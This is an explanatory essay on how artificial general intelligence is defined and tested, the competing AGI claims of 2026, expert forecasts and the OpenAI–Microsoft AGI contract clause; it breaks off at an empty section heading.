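# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, how to judge whether it has arrived, and whether it would rank with nuclear fission and the printing press

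## What artificial general intelligence means and what is claimed for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose abilities are as broad as a human's, but people agree on little beyond that. In *AGI*, a short briefing note, the research nonprofit METR says that definitions vary, but gives the common one as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Several AI companies have made AGI their stated goal. In September 2026, the president of one of them, OpenAI, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI was here. Others think it is still some years off, and some people on both sides expect AI to matter as much as the printing press or nuclear fission did.

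Narrow AI does one kind of task. A chess engine can beat any human at chess but cannot write a letter. AGI would do roughly the full range of mental work that people do and, by some definitions, manual work too. Superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans in every field, though its definitions also vary. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, whose essay the Russian article *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises, reserves the term superintelligence for a system that reliably beats large teams of specialists at work that takes people years.

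These vary in two separate ways, so they don't fit on a single scale: how many kinds of task a system can attempt (its breadth) and how well it does them (its level). A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that the first large language models, the programs behind chatbots, were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI came with those early models. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford made this argument in a 2023 essay, because the models did things nobody had directly trained them to do. If "general" refers only to breadth, he has a point. But most people also expect a human level of skill, and Agüera y Arcas himself observes that many now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

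### How the term became a company goal

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that armies or factories could use almost anywhere they would otherwise need a human mind. So from the beginning, machines were judged by the human work they could take over.

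Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and others revived the term and popularized it among researchers. People who had come through the AI winter of the 1990s, a low point in the field's cycle of boom and bust, rallied around it. By Goertzel's account, anyone who even talked about building thinking machines during that winter looked like "a nutcase". He calls human-level intelligence "an arbitrary point", and he and his colleagues expected machines to pass it.

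Companies then took over the term. Legg co-founded DeepMind, which now belongs to Google. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and METR counts xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek among the others that intend to build it. Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026. In November he said that AGI remained the company's guiding ambition, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). According to Musser, the term has steered trillions of dollars of investment, so many people have a reason to care what counts as AGI.

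### Definitions, tests and thresholds

A definition states what AGI is. A test is a procedure that someone can run on a particular system, and a threshold is the result at which they agree to call the system AGI.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), for example, lists many proposals, including one by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. They take generality to mean success at very different kinds of work, and they count success at eight of ten named tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Someone who accepts their idea of generality can still object that these are the wrong ten tasks, or that eight is too few.

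The systems that people now argue over are language models, or have one at their core. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a passage of text. People disagree about whether this task is narrow. To predict well, a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, and Agüera y Arcas thinks that language opens the way to everything else because it doesn't limit users to a fixed list of requests. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, but he says that linguistic and reasoning abilities are harder to separate in a language model. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, is unpersuaded. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a human and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better.

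A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. During a test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, and changing the harness can change the score greatly. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the claims of September 2026, scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with one harness and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning between requests.

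### Two definitions that people run together

On the any-task definition, a system is AGI if it can do all or nearly all the tasks humans can do. OpenAI's charter contains a version limited to economically valuable work. The version METR uses for its own purposes is AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months.

On the science definition, a system is AGI if it can generate new scientific knowledge, which means finding out something that no human knew.

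A machine that could do everything humans do could also do science, but hardly any working definition requires literally everything. Because original research is a rare occupation, a machine could take on nearly all jobs without being able to do it. A machine might also prove theorems but be hopeless at running a shop. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. By that account, Astra goes a fair way towards meeting the any-task definition but hardly any way towards meeting the science definition.

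Public accounts still tend to join the two. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in Las Vegas on 1 December 2026 that the company's next models would help people to engineer, to build new things and to "discover new science" (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). He may be right about all of these, but each claim needs its own evidence, because a system's proof in number theory doesn't show that it could run a payroll department.

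### The claims of September 2026

*奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese report by 新智元, describes an earnings call on 26 August in which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that for many tasks the industry could claim to have achieved AGI. But he added that the industry had not settled what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI. The report also says that Altman gave the end of 2026 as his own date for AGI in an interview that came out the same day.

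OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. At a news conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". The next day, Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read this as a claim about history, noting that OpenAI had not officially declared that it had built AGI and that Brockman had not said that anyone had measured it. Brockman was more direct in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

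Within days Huang had dropped his hedge and written on X, "AGI has arrived." His post also cited the Nvidia hardware behind Astra, as Kanchwala noted in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, with 400,000 more on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). Brockman's company sells the model and Huang's sells the chips, which is a reason to want evidence for their claims, though it doesn't make either man wrong.

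The AGI Society replied to Brockman and Huang on 10 September: "Neither statement specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold for AGI." The society added that no generally accepted test exists. It then compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which Brockman and Huang had not done. It found evidence in Astra's favour on several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others.

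The society also cautioned against crediting Astra with another system's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the puzzle benchmark, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

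Huang's statement has been true since at least 2023 by Agüera y Arcas's definition, but it is false by Bach's. Huang did not say which definition he meant, so his statement can't be confirmed or refuted.

### Later claims, up to December

Google DeepMind took a different line. On 16 September, as Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported, it said that AGI was close and founded an institute to ask what comes next. In October Hassabis put the date at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Less than a year earlier he had said five to ten years. Among the things he has listed as missing are memory, consistent reasoning and the ability to go on learning after training. Legg, who had helped to popularise the term in the first place, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%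 in November, as Inc. Russia reported. Both men were therefore saying that it had not arrived. (Google competes with OpenAI, so the caution about motives applies here too.)

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, described it as almost certainly the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the Lean community, which uses a programming language of that name to check proofs by computer, had verified the proof. By 27 November, according to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had also finished a series of successful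 technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised the problem as solved.

Elon Musk responded on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista noted in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) that he did not identify a model or offer specific evidence in the post. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that cars still could not drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours, and that no robot came close to an untrained 8-year-old. "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence," he wrote in the exchange, which NDTV reproduced in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training.

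Musk and LeCun judged Claude by different standards. Musk used a scientific result and LeCun the range of ordinary human tasks, including physical ones, so both could have every fact right and still disagree. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, tried to bridge the two views. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as arguing that what keeps models from surpassing people in every field is no longer intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He may be right, but on the any-task definition, lacking these things still counts against the models, whatever the cause.

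### The claim that it would be a turning point in history

How much AGI would matter is a separate question from whether it has arrived. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called AI more profound than fire or electricity. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, opened Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) by claiming that AI is the biggest thing since Johannes Gutenberg's printing press. He reasons that the press itself mattered less than its secondary effects, among which he counts the Reformation and the scientific method, and that the secondary effects of AI have only begun to show.

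Most statements of this kind are about AI broadly, not AGI. These include Pichai's and Wheeler's statements, Kavukcuoglu's remark that AI is "probably the most important technology of our time", and the "new renaissance" that Altman described in Las Vegas. Wheeler mentions general AI only near the end of his essay, as a project still under way. He means an algorithm that can improve itself, which matches neither the any-task definition nor the science definition. Someone could consistently think that AI will rank with printing and that AGI will never exist, so anyone who quotes these men in support of a claim about AGI has to explain why what they say about AI also applies to AGI.

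The comparisons with nuclear fission are more relevant, but they measure different things. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Wang ranked the Riemann proof far above the making of the atomic bomb as an intellectual feat, though a theorem can be harder than a bomb and still change much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, was thinking of danger. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stockpile is not yet deadly, but the same process might reach that level. In his view, the methods behind the proof might likewise carry over to making AI better at making AI. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in full.

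Defining AGI by its economic effects can also decide in advance whether it would be a historical turning point. METR notes that some people define it this way and cites two examples: $100 billion in profits, and 10% growth in world output, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed. A company could earn the profits without changing the course of history. But 10% growth in the world economy would be a turning point whatever caused it, so under that definition the claim that AGI would be a turning point is true but uninformative. AI defined by the size of its effect on society has a separate name, transformative AI. To find out whether AGI would have such an effect, one has to define it by what it can do.

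## The choices that fix a definition of AGI

Anyone who defines AGI by what it can do still has to decide which tasks count, whom the machine has to match, how many of the tasks it has to manage, and at what price. They also have to decide whether the machine must already have its skills or may learn them on the job, whether a bundle of separate programs counts as one system, and whether a laboratory prototype is enough.

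### Which tasks, and compared with whom

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by whether they require a machine to do anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. No machine could meet the first requirement because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) points out, an unrestricted class of tasks includes problems that no program can solve, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop running.

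So nearly everyone resorts to a list of things humans do. "Anything humans can do" is closest to what most people understand by the term, but it counts party tricks as much as surgery. OpenAI's charter uses paid work, which is easier to list and ties the definition to economic effects but leaves out unpaid work such as bringing up a child.

Descriptions of human-level machine intelligence used to include physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, says that common definitions dropped physical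 tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. One can defend the change by pointing out that a paralysed physicist is no less intelligent than any other. But a machine that can't do physical tasks can't do a large part of the world's work, so anyone who leaves those tasks out of the definition also has to give up claims about AGI's consequences that depend on them.

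The choice of which people to compare machines with is just as open, because there is no single human level. People differ in schooling, culture and the tools they have, and Majumdar notes that there is no agreed way to average over these differences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI. One compares machines with a typical human across most professions, another with a well-educated adult, and a third with the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

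A typical adult can't draft a contract or read an X-ray, so a machine could match typical adults at most professions while being bad at all of them. No human has ever matched the best expert in every field, and a machine that did would be close to superintelligence. For an employer, the most useful comparison is with a skilled professional in each field, because that is who the employer would otherwise hire. This is still a demanding standard for one machine, since no single person is a good lawyer, accountant and radiologist.

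### How many of the tasks, and at what cost

If a definition requires success on "all" tasks, a single failure disqualifies a system, while "most" lets a system pass even if it fails nearly half of them. Majumdar gives two ways to be more exact. One is the system's average score, with each task weighted by how often it comes up. The other is the score the system reaches on at least a stated share of tasks.

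Different pass rules can give opposite verdicts on the same systems. Suppose system A scores 100 on nine-tenths of the tasks and zero on the rest, while system B scores 90 on everything. Both average 90. If the rule is at least 80 points on 95% of tasks, B passes and A fails. If the rule is at least 95 points on 90% of tasks, A passes and B fails. The weights matter too, since A's average falls if the tasks it fails become more common, even though A hasn't changed. Majumdar derives the general result that when a system does very badly on some group of tasks, an arbitrarily small shift in the mix of tasks can be enough to stop it from qualifying as AGI.

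Another choice is the budget, which for Majumdar covers computation, memory, time, the number of attempts and the use of outside tools. A cost limit narrows a definition from what is possible to what somebody might actually buy. It also makes AGI depend partly on the price of chips and electricity, which is awkward for anyone who thinks of AGI as a kind of mind. A cost limit matters less for the science definition, because a cure for a disease would be worth having at many times the normal cost of research. Limits on time and attempts depend on the task. A system that is right once in a hundred tries may be very good at finding proofs, because a computer can check them, but it would be too unreliable to answer emergency calls.

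### Learning, bundles and prototypes

Goldfeder and colleagues also separate definitions that require a machine to do tasks from those that require it to learn them. The case for doing is that an evaluator can set the tasks today and look at the results, and an employer rarely cares how a worker came by a skill. The case for learning is that any list of tasks goes out of date, and that human recruits are not much use on their first day either. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer learning, partly because it comes with an obvious measure, the speed at which a system picks up something new. (François Chollet's definition, based on the efficiency of learning, belongs to the same family.)

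A definition of AGI has to settle what counts as a single system. Suppose someone puts a chess engine, a translation program and ten thousand other specialist programs behind one menu. If that bundle counts as one system, developers could reach AGI by adding enough specialist programs, without building anything general. But excluding all bundles would be too strict. Goldfeder and colleagues note that some language models route each query to specialised parts of themselves, and Musser reports that today's models can call on other programs where they are weak. A reasonable rule would be to count a bundle as one system if a user can give it an unfamiliar job without having to choose the part that does it.

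The definition should also list the tools that come with the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observe in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the same model can have very different capabilities depending on the tools and environment people give it.

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into stages. The capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then it goes into widely used products, and later it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right. Capability is the right stage to look at if the question is whether the machine exists. Use is easier for outsiders to observe and harder to fake, but a law or a high price can keep a capable machine out of use for years.

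### Grids and levels

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, a grid with no single threshold for AGI. It sorts systems by performance, in six levels, and by generality, which is either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance compared with people |
| --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | none |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
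| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human |

Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and AlphaGo, which beat champion Go players, are Virtuoso but narrow. To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and her colleagues placed the chatbots of their day in the general column, but only at the Emerging level. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces part of the grid, lists Virtuoso AGI as not yet achieved.

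The grid lets people describe a system as general but still not very good, which the term AGI alone does not. But it leaves most of the choices above open. Scientific American notes that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human benchmark. Morris replied that finding the right tasks was still an active area of research. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (May 2026), a follow-up from a group with a corresponding author at Google, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

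Another weakness is that the grid gives each system one row, even if it is an expert at mathematics and a beginner at bookkeeping.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade breadth more finely, with five levels of generality where the grid has two columns. They also separate generality from other properties that people tend to include in it, such as autonomy and efficacy. Autonomy ranges from a single automated task under direct oversight to every task with no oversight. Efficacy covers how much a system can change its surroundings, and whether it acts in a simulation, on the real world through human intermediaries, or on the physical world directly. They grade the complexity of the goals a system can pursue as well, from one simple aim to goals it sets for itself.

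A chatbot that can advise on any subject but can act only through its user could therefore score high on generality and low on autonomy. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so this chatbot would not qualify, however good its advice was. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel doubt that full autonomy is desirable unless the system's powers are tightly limited and its behaviour reliably matches what the people in charge want, because full autonomy means those people lose control.

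### A definition with the blanks filled in

The most complete definition in current use comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction). For its survey of April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

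In effect this is the Expert level of the grid with a task list, a share and a price. Several of the details matter more than they may appear to:

- The comparator is the professional of 2025. If it moved with the times, workers who used AI to do better would keep raising the standard that the AI had to meet.
- The 90% applies inside each occupation. Had it applied to all office work taken together, a system could fail at everything that actuaries do and still pass. As it stands, one stubborn occupation can block the whole claim.
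- Few employers would pay five times a worker's wage, except for speed or where workers are scarce. AGI in this sense could be on sale for some time before many people used it.
- A robot is unnecessary, and so is any ability to learn on the job, provided the system already has the skills.

The institute asked its panel whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

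People often quote 2050 without mentioning that it is conditional. Multiplying the two medians, a rough method, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not must be later. The definition also varies. A footnote to the institute's summary describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from the top tenth to the very best and drops both the price limit and the requirement to cover every occupation, so a forecaster who had the footnote in mind would have been answering a different question.

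Suppose a system called Quill is on sale and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on 95% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Work that would cost $200 from a tax adviser costs $1,200 from Quill. Because this is six times the human price, Quill is not AGI by the institute's definition. Without the price limit, it would be. If Quill's owner then found cheaper electricity and lowered the charge to $1,000, Quill would become AGI under the full definition too, with no change in its abilities.

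### How wording moves the forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the arrival of human-level machines since 2016, and its surveys use two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Because occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

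Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest survey of researchers, gives 2042 as the year by which respondents see a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and 2098, 56 years later, for the automation of every occupation. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. The previous survey's dates were 2047 and 2116.

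Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Changing the question moves the date about three times as far as those eight years of AI research did.

AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large, but thinks the different definitions and phrasing may contribute. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted most of their report, which they checked and revised.) But the definition is about machines that people could build, so deployment can explain the gap only if respondents misread it. "Every occupation" may also bring to mind particular jobs, such as midwife or priest, while "every task" remains abstract, though this is also a guess. AI Impacts asked only some of the participants about high-level machine intelligence, so the gap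 does not mean that any individual gave contradictory answers.

Only 10% of the people invited replied, and the 1,580 whose answers counted probably include too few researchers from the leading companies. These faults in the sample are a reason to doubt 2042 as a date, but they do much less to explain the gap between the two figures, since both came from the same survey.

A looser definition brings AGI closer still. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said such systems already existed, and another 24.3% expected them within two years. "A wide range" is a much easier standard than "every occupation", but wording can't account for the whole difference from the Forecasting Research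 Institute's results, because its panel was made up of different people and OpenAI launched Astra between the two surveys.

### The view that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig took this position in 2023, asking for breadth but no high level of performance. Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, also took it in a 2026 *Nature* comment, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". Goldfeder and colleagues cite the comment as a claim that AGI has arrived and object that language alone is not enough for intelligence. They point to the coffee test, which tests whether a machine can adapt to an unfamiliar kitchen.

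People who say that AGI is here often accuse their opponents of moving the goalposts. Researchers call this the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Musser says the field redrew the boundary between machine and human after programs won at chess, after they won at Go, and after the rise of chatbots.

The accusation of moving the goalposts is sometimes fair, but changing a test can be sensible. Winning at chess was only ever evidence of intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it was poor evidence, because the machine could do nothing else. Changing the definition itself after seeing a result is harder to excuse when the result is the only reason given. Some definitions have also become easier to meet by dropping physical tasks, which helps those who say AGI has arrived.

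Most of this dispute goes away when generality and performance are rated separately, as they are in the Levels of AGI grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are talking about generality, while critics such as Bach want a much higher level of performance. Someone who says only that "AGI is here" claims generality without specifying the level of performance.

### The view that the term should go

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, she says, and these can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing so quickly, but that rapid change also makes them poor at long-term planning.

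Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, similarly argue that humans seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player of all time, but ordinary software beats him easily, and no human can echolocate as well as a bat. Hassabis and Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, and that people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

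I think Goldfeder and colleagues win that exchange, but it matters less than they suppose. The any-task definition doesn't need humans to be general in any deep sense. It uses what humans do as a list of tasks, much as a decathlon uses ten events without implying that there are no others. They foresee this reply and answer, correctly, that words matter when a whole field takes its direction from them. Their other main argument is that a specialist will beat a generalist when resources are limited. That may well be so, but most definitions of AGI require a machine to match people, which it could do while losing to a specialist program at every task.

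Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The new term has most of the same difficulties as the old one. Anyone testing for it would still need a list of human tasks and a group of humans to compare it with, and would have to decide what counts as useful, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave open.

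Majumdar asks only that anyone claiming AGI state the tasks, their mix, the scoring and the budget. Until they do, he concludes, the claim is undefined rather than false. He also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly for every possible system. This follows Rice's theorem, a classic result that applies to almost any interesting question about what programs do, including whether a spell-checker works. People still test and buy spell-checkers, because evidence about one program on a stated set of tasks doesn't require a method that works for all programs.

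AGI can be a real prospect even if its definition leaves those details open. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin, but a driver heading south from Munich can tell they are getting closer, and at the top of a pass they know they have arrived. A vague definition is likewise enough for someone deciding whether to take the prospect of AGI seriously, but not for someone who has to determine whether AGI exists on a particular day.

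### What can depend on the definition

Governments sometimes need a definition that settles which systems count as AGI. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation that fits every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

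The best-documented case is a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. For years, it said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The only public guide to where "pre-AGI" ended was the definition in OpenAI's charter, and its phrase "most economically valuable work" is hard to apply in a contract.

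The companies privately defined AGI by profit. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is at least easier to measure than intelligence, but under this definition a machine that did every human job at a loss would not have counted as AGI, while a very profitable narrow product might have.

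Under new terms announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service would last until AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it, which is presumably why they wanted a third party.

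The panel's role didn't last long. In February 2026 the two companies still said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to models and products until 2032 but lost exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it is gone. When Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era less than five months later, none of the terms announced in April depended on whether he was right.

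## Testing whether a system can do any human task

A definition that requires a system to do any human task covers thousands of kinds of work, far more than anyone could test. Evaluators have to test a sample and generalize from it, so their verdict depends heavily on which tasks they pick and what they count as success.

### What two of the definitions cover

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for Turing's imitation game. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The AGI Society includes his test in its list of proposals for judging general intelligence. The test counts whole jobs, including manual ones, so a system that can keep a hotel's accounts but can't clean its rooms can do one of those two jobs.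 Because the result is a fraction, the test can also measure the progress of systems that are far from passing.

OpenAI's charter requires a "highly autonomous" system to "outperform humans", not just do acceptable work, but only at "most economically valuable work". Physical work counts too, since much of it is economically valuable. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. If office jobs pay better than manual ones, a machine could do the work that earns most of a country's wages before it could do the work that takes up most of the hours.

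Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), objects that "economically valuable" is a value judgement because it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She has a point. If "most" is measured by share of wages, a large pay rise for nurses would put AGI further off.

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared Brockman's announcement with the charter's wording, the obvious standard to hold OpenAI to. The company has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools, whereas the charter at least refers to something an evaluator can list.

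### Running the test

A fair test of either definition would go roughly like this:

1. List the work. The US government's O*NET database breaks occupations down into tasks, which is a good start. Anything the definition excludes should come off the list before testing begins.
2. Draw tasks from the list at random, in proportion to how much of each people do, and keep them secret so that developers can't train a system on them.
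3. Fix the standard of success in advance. It might be that a paying client would accept the work, or that experts who don't know which is which rate it at least as good as a professional's.
4. Give the human and the machine the same materials, time and budget, and the same chance to ask questions.
5. Report the results for each occupation, failures included, before averaging anything.

It is easy to misjudge whether a system can do a whole job from how well it does each task. In a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic estimates how much of each occupation the model can perform. It weights each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job. That is better than counting tasks, but some failures make the rest of the work worthless. A pharmacist who does everything well except check for dangerous drug combinations might score 95%, but couldn't be trusted with the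 job.

The sample also has to be large. Suppose an evaluator sets 30 tasks per occupation, as one of the largest existing benchmarks does. A system that fails at a tenth of an occupation's tasks would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). A perfect score is therefore only just enough, by the usual statistical standard, to show that a system succeeds more than 90% of the time, and a score with one failure is not enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires success on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and no existing benchmark is large enough to establish that.

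### Twenty steps in a row

Many jobs are chains of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job correctly 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. A four-point improvement that would look minor on a benchmark therefore more than doubles the number of jobs completed correctly. To complete 95% of them, the system would need to get 99.7% of steps right.

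This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody fixes them. A system that caught and fixed half its own mistakes would get 97.5% of steps right instead of 95%, and would finish 60% of jobs instead of 36%. People also make mistakes at every stage of their work, and succeed largely because they notice them. Mistakes can also cluster. If a system makes most of its mistakes when it misunderstands the whole assignment, it will fail some jobs completely but finish more than 36% of them.

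It matters to an employer whether a system sometimes fails on any question or always fails on the same ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model in Brockman's announcement, on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that, on a benchmark about real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A system would get that result if it had a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, or if it always answered the same 62.5% correctly and always failed the rest. In the first case users would have to check every answer, but in the second they could learn which questions not to give it.

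### Time horizons

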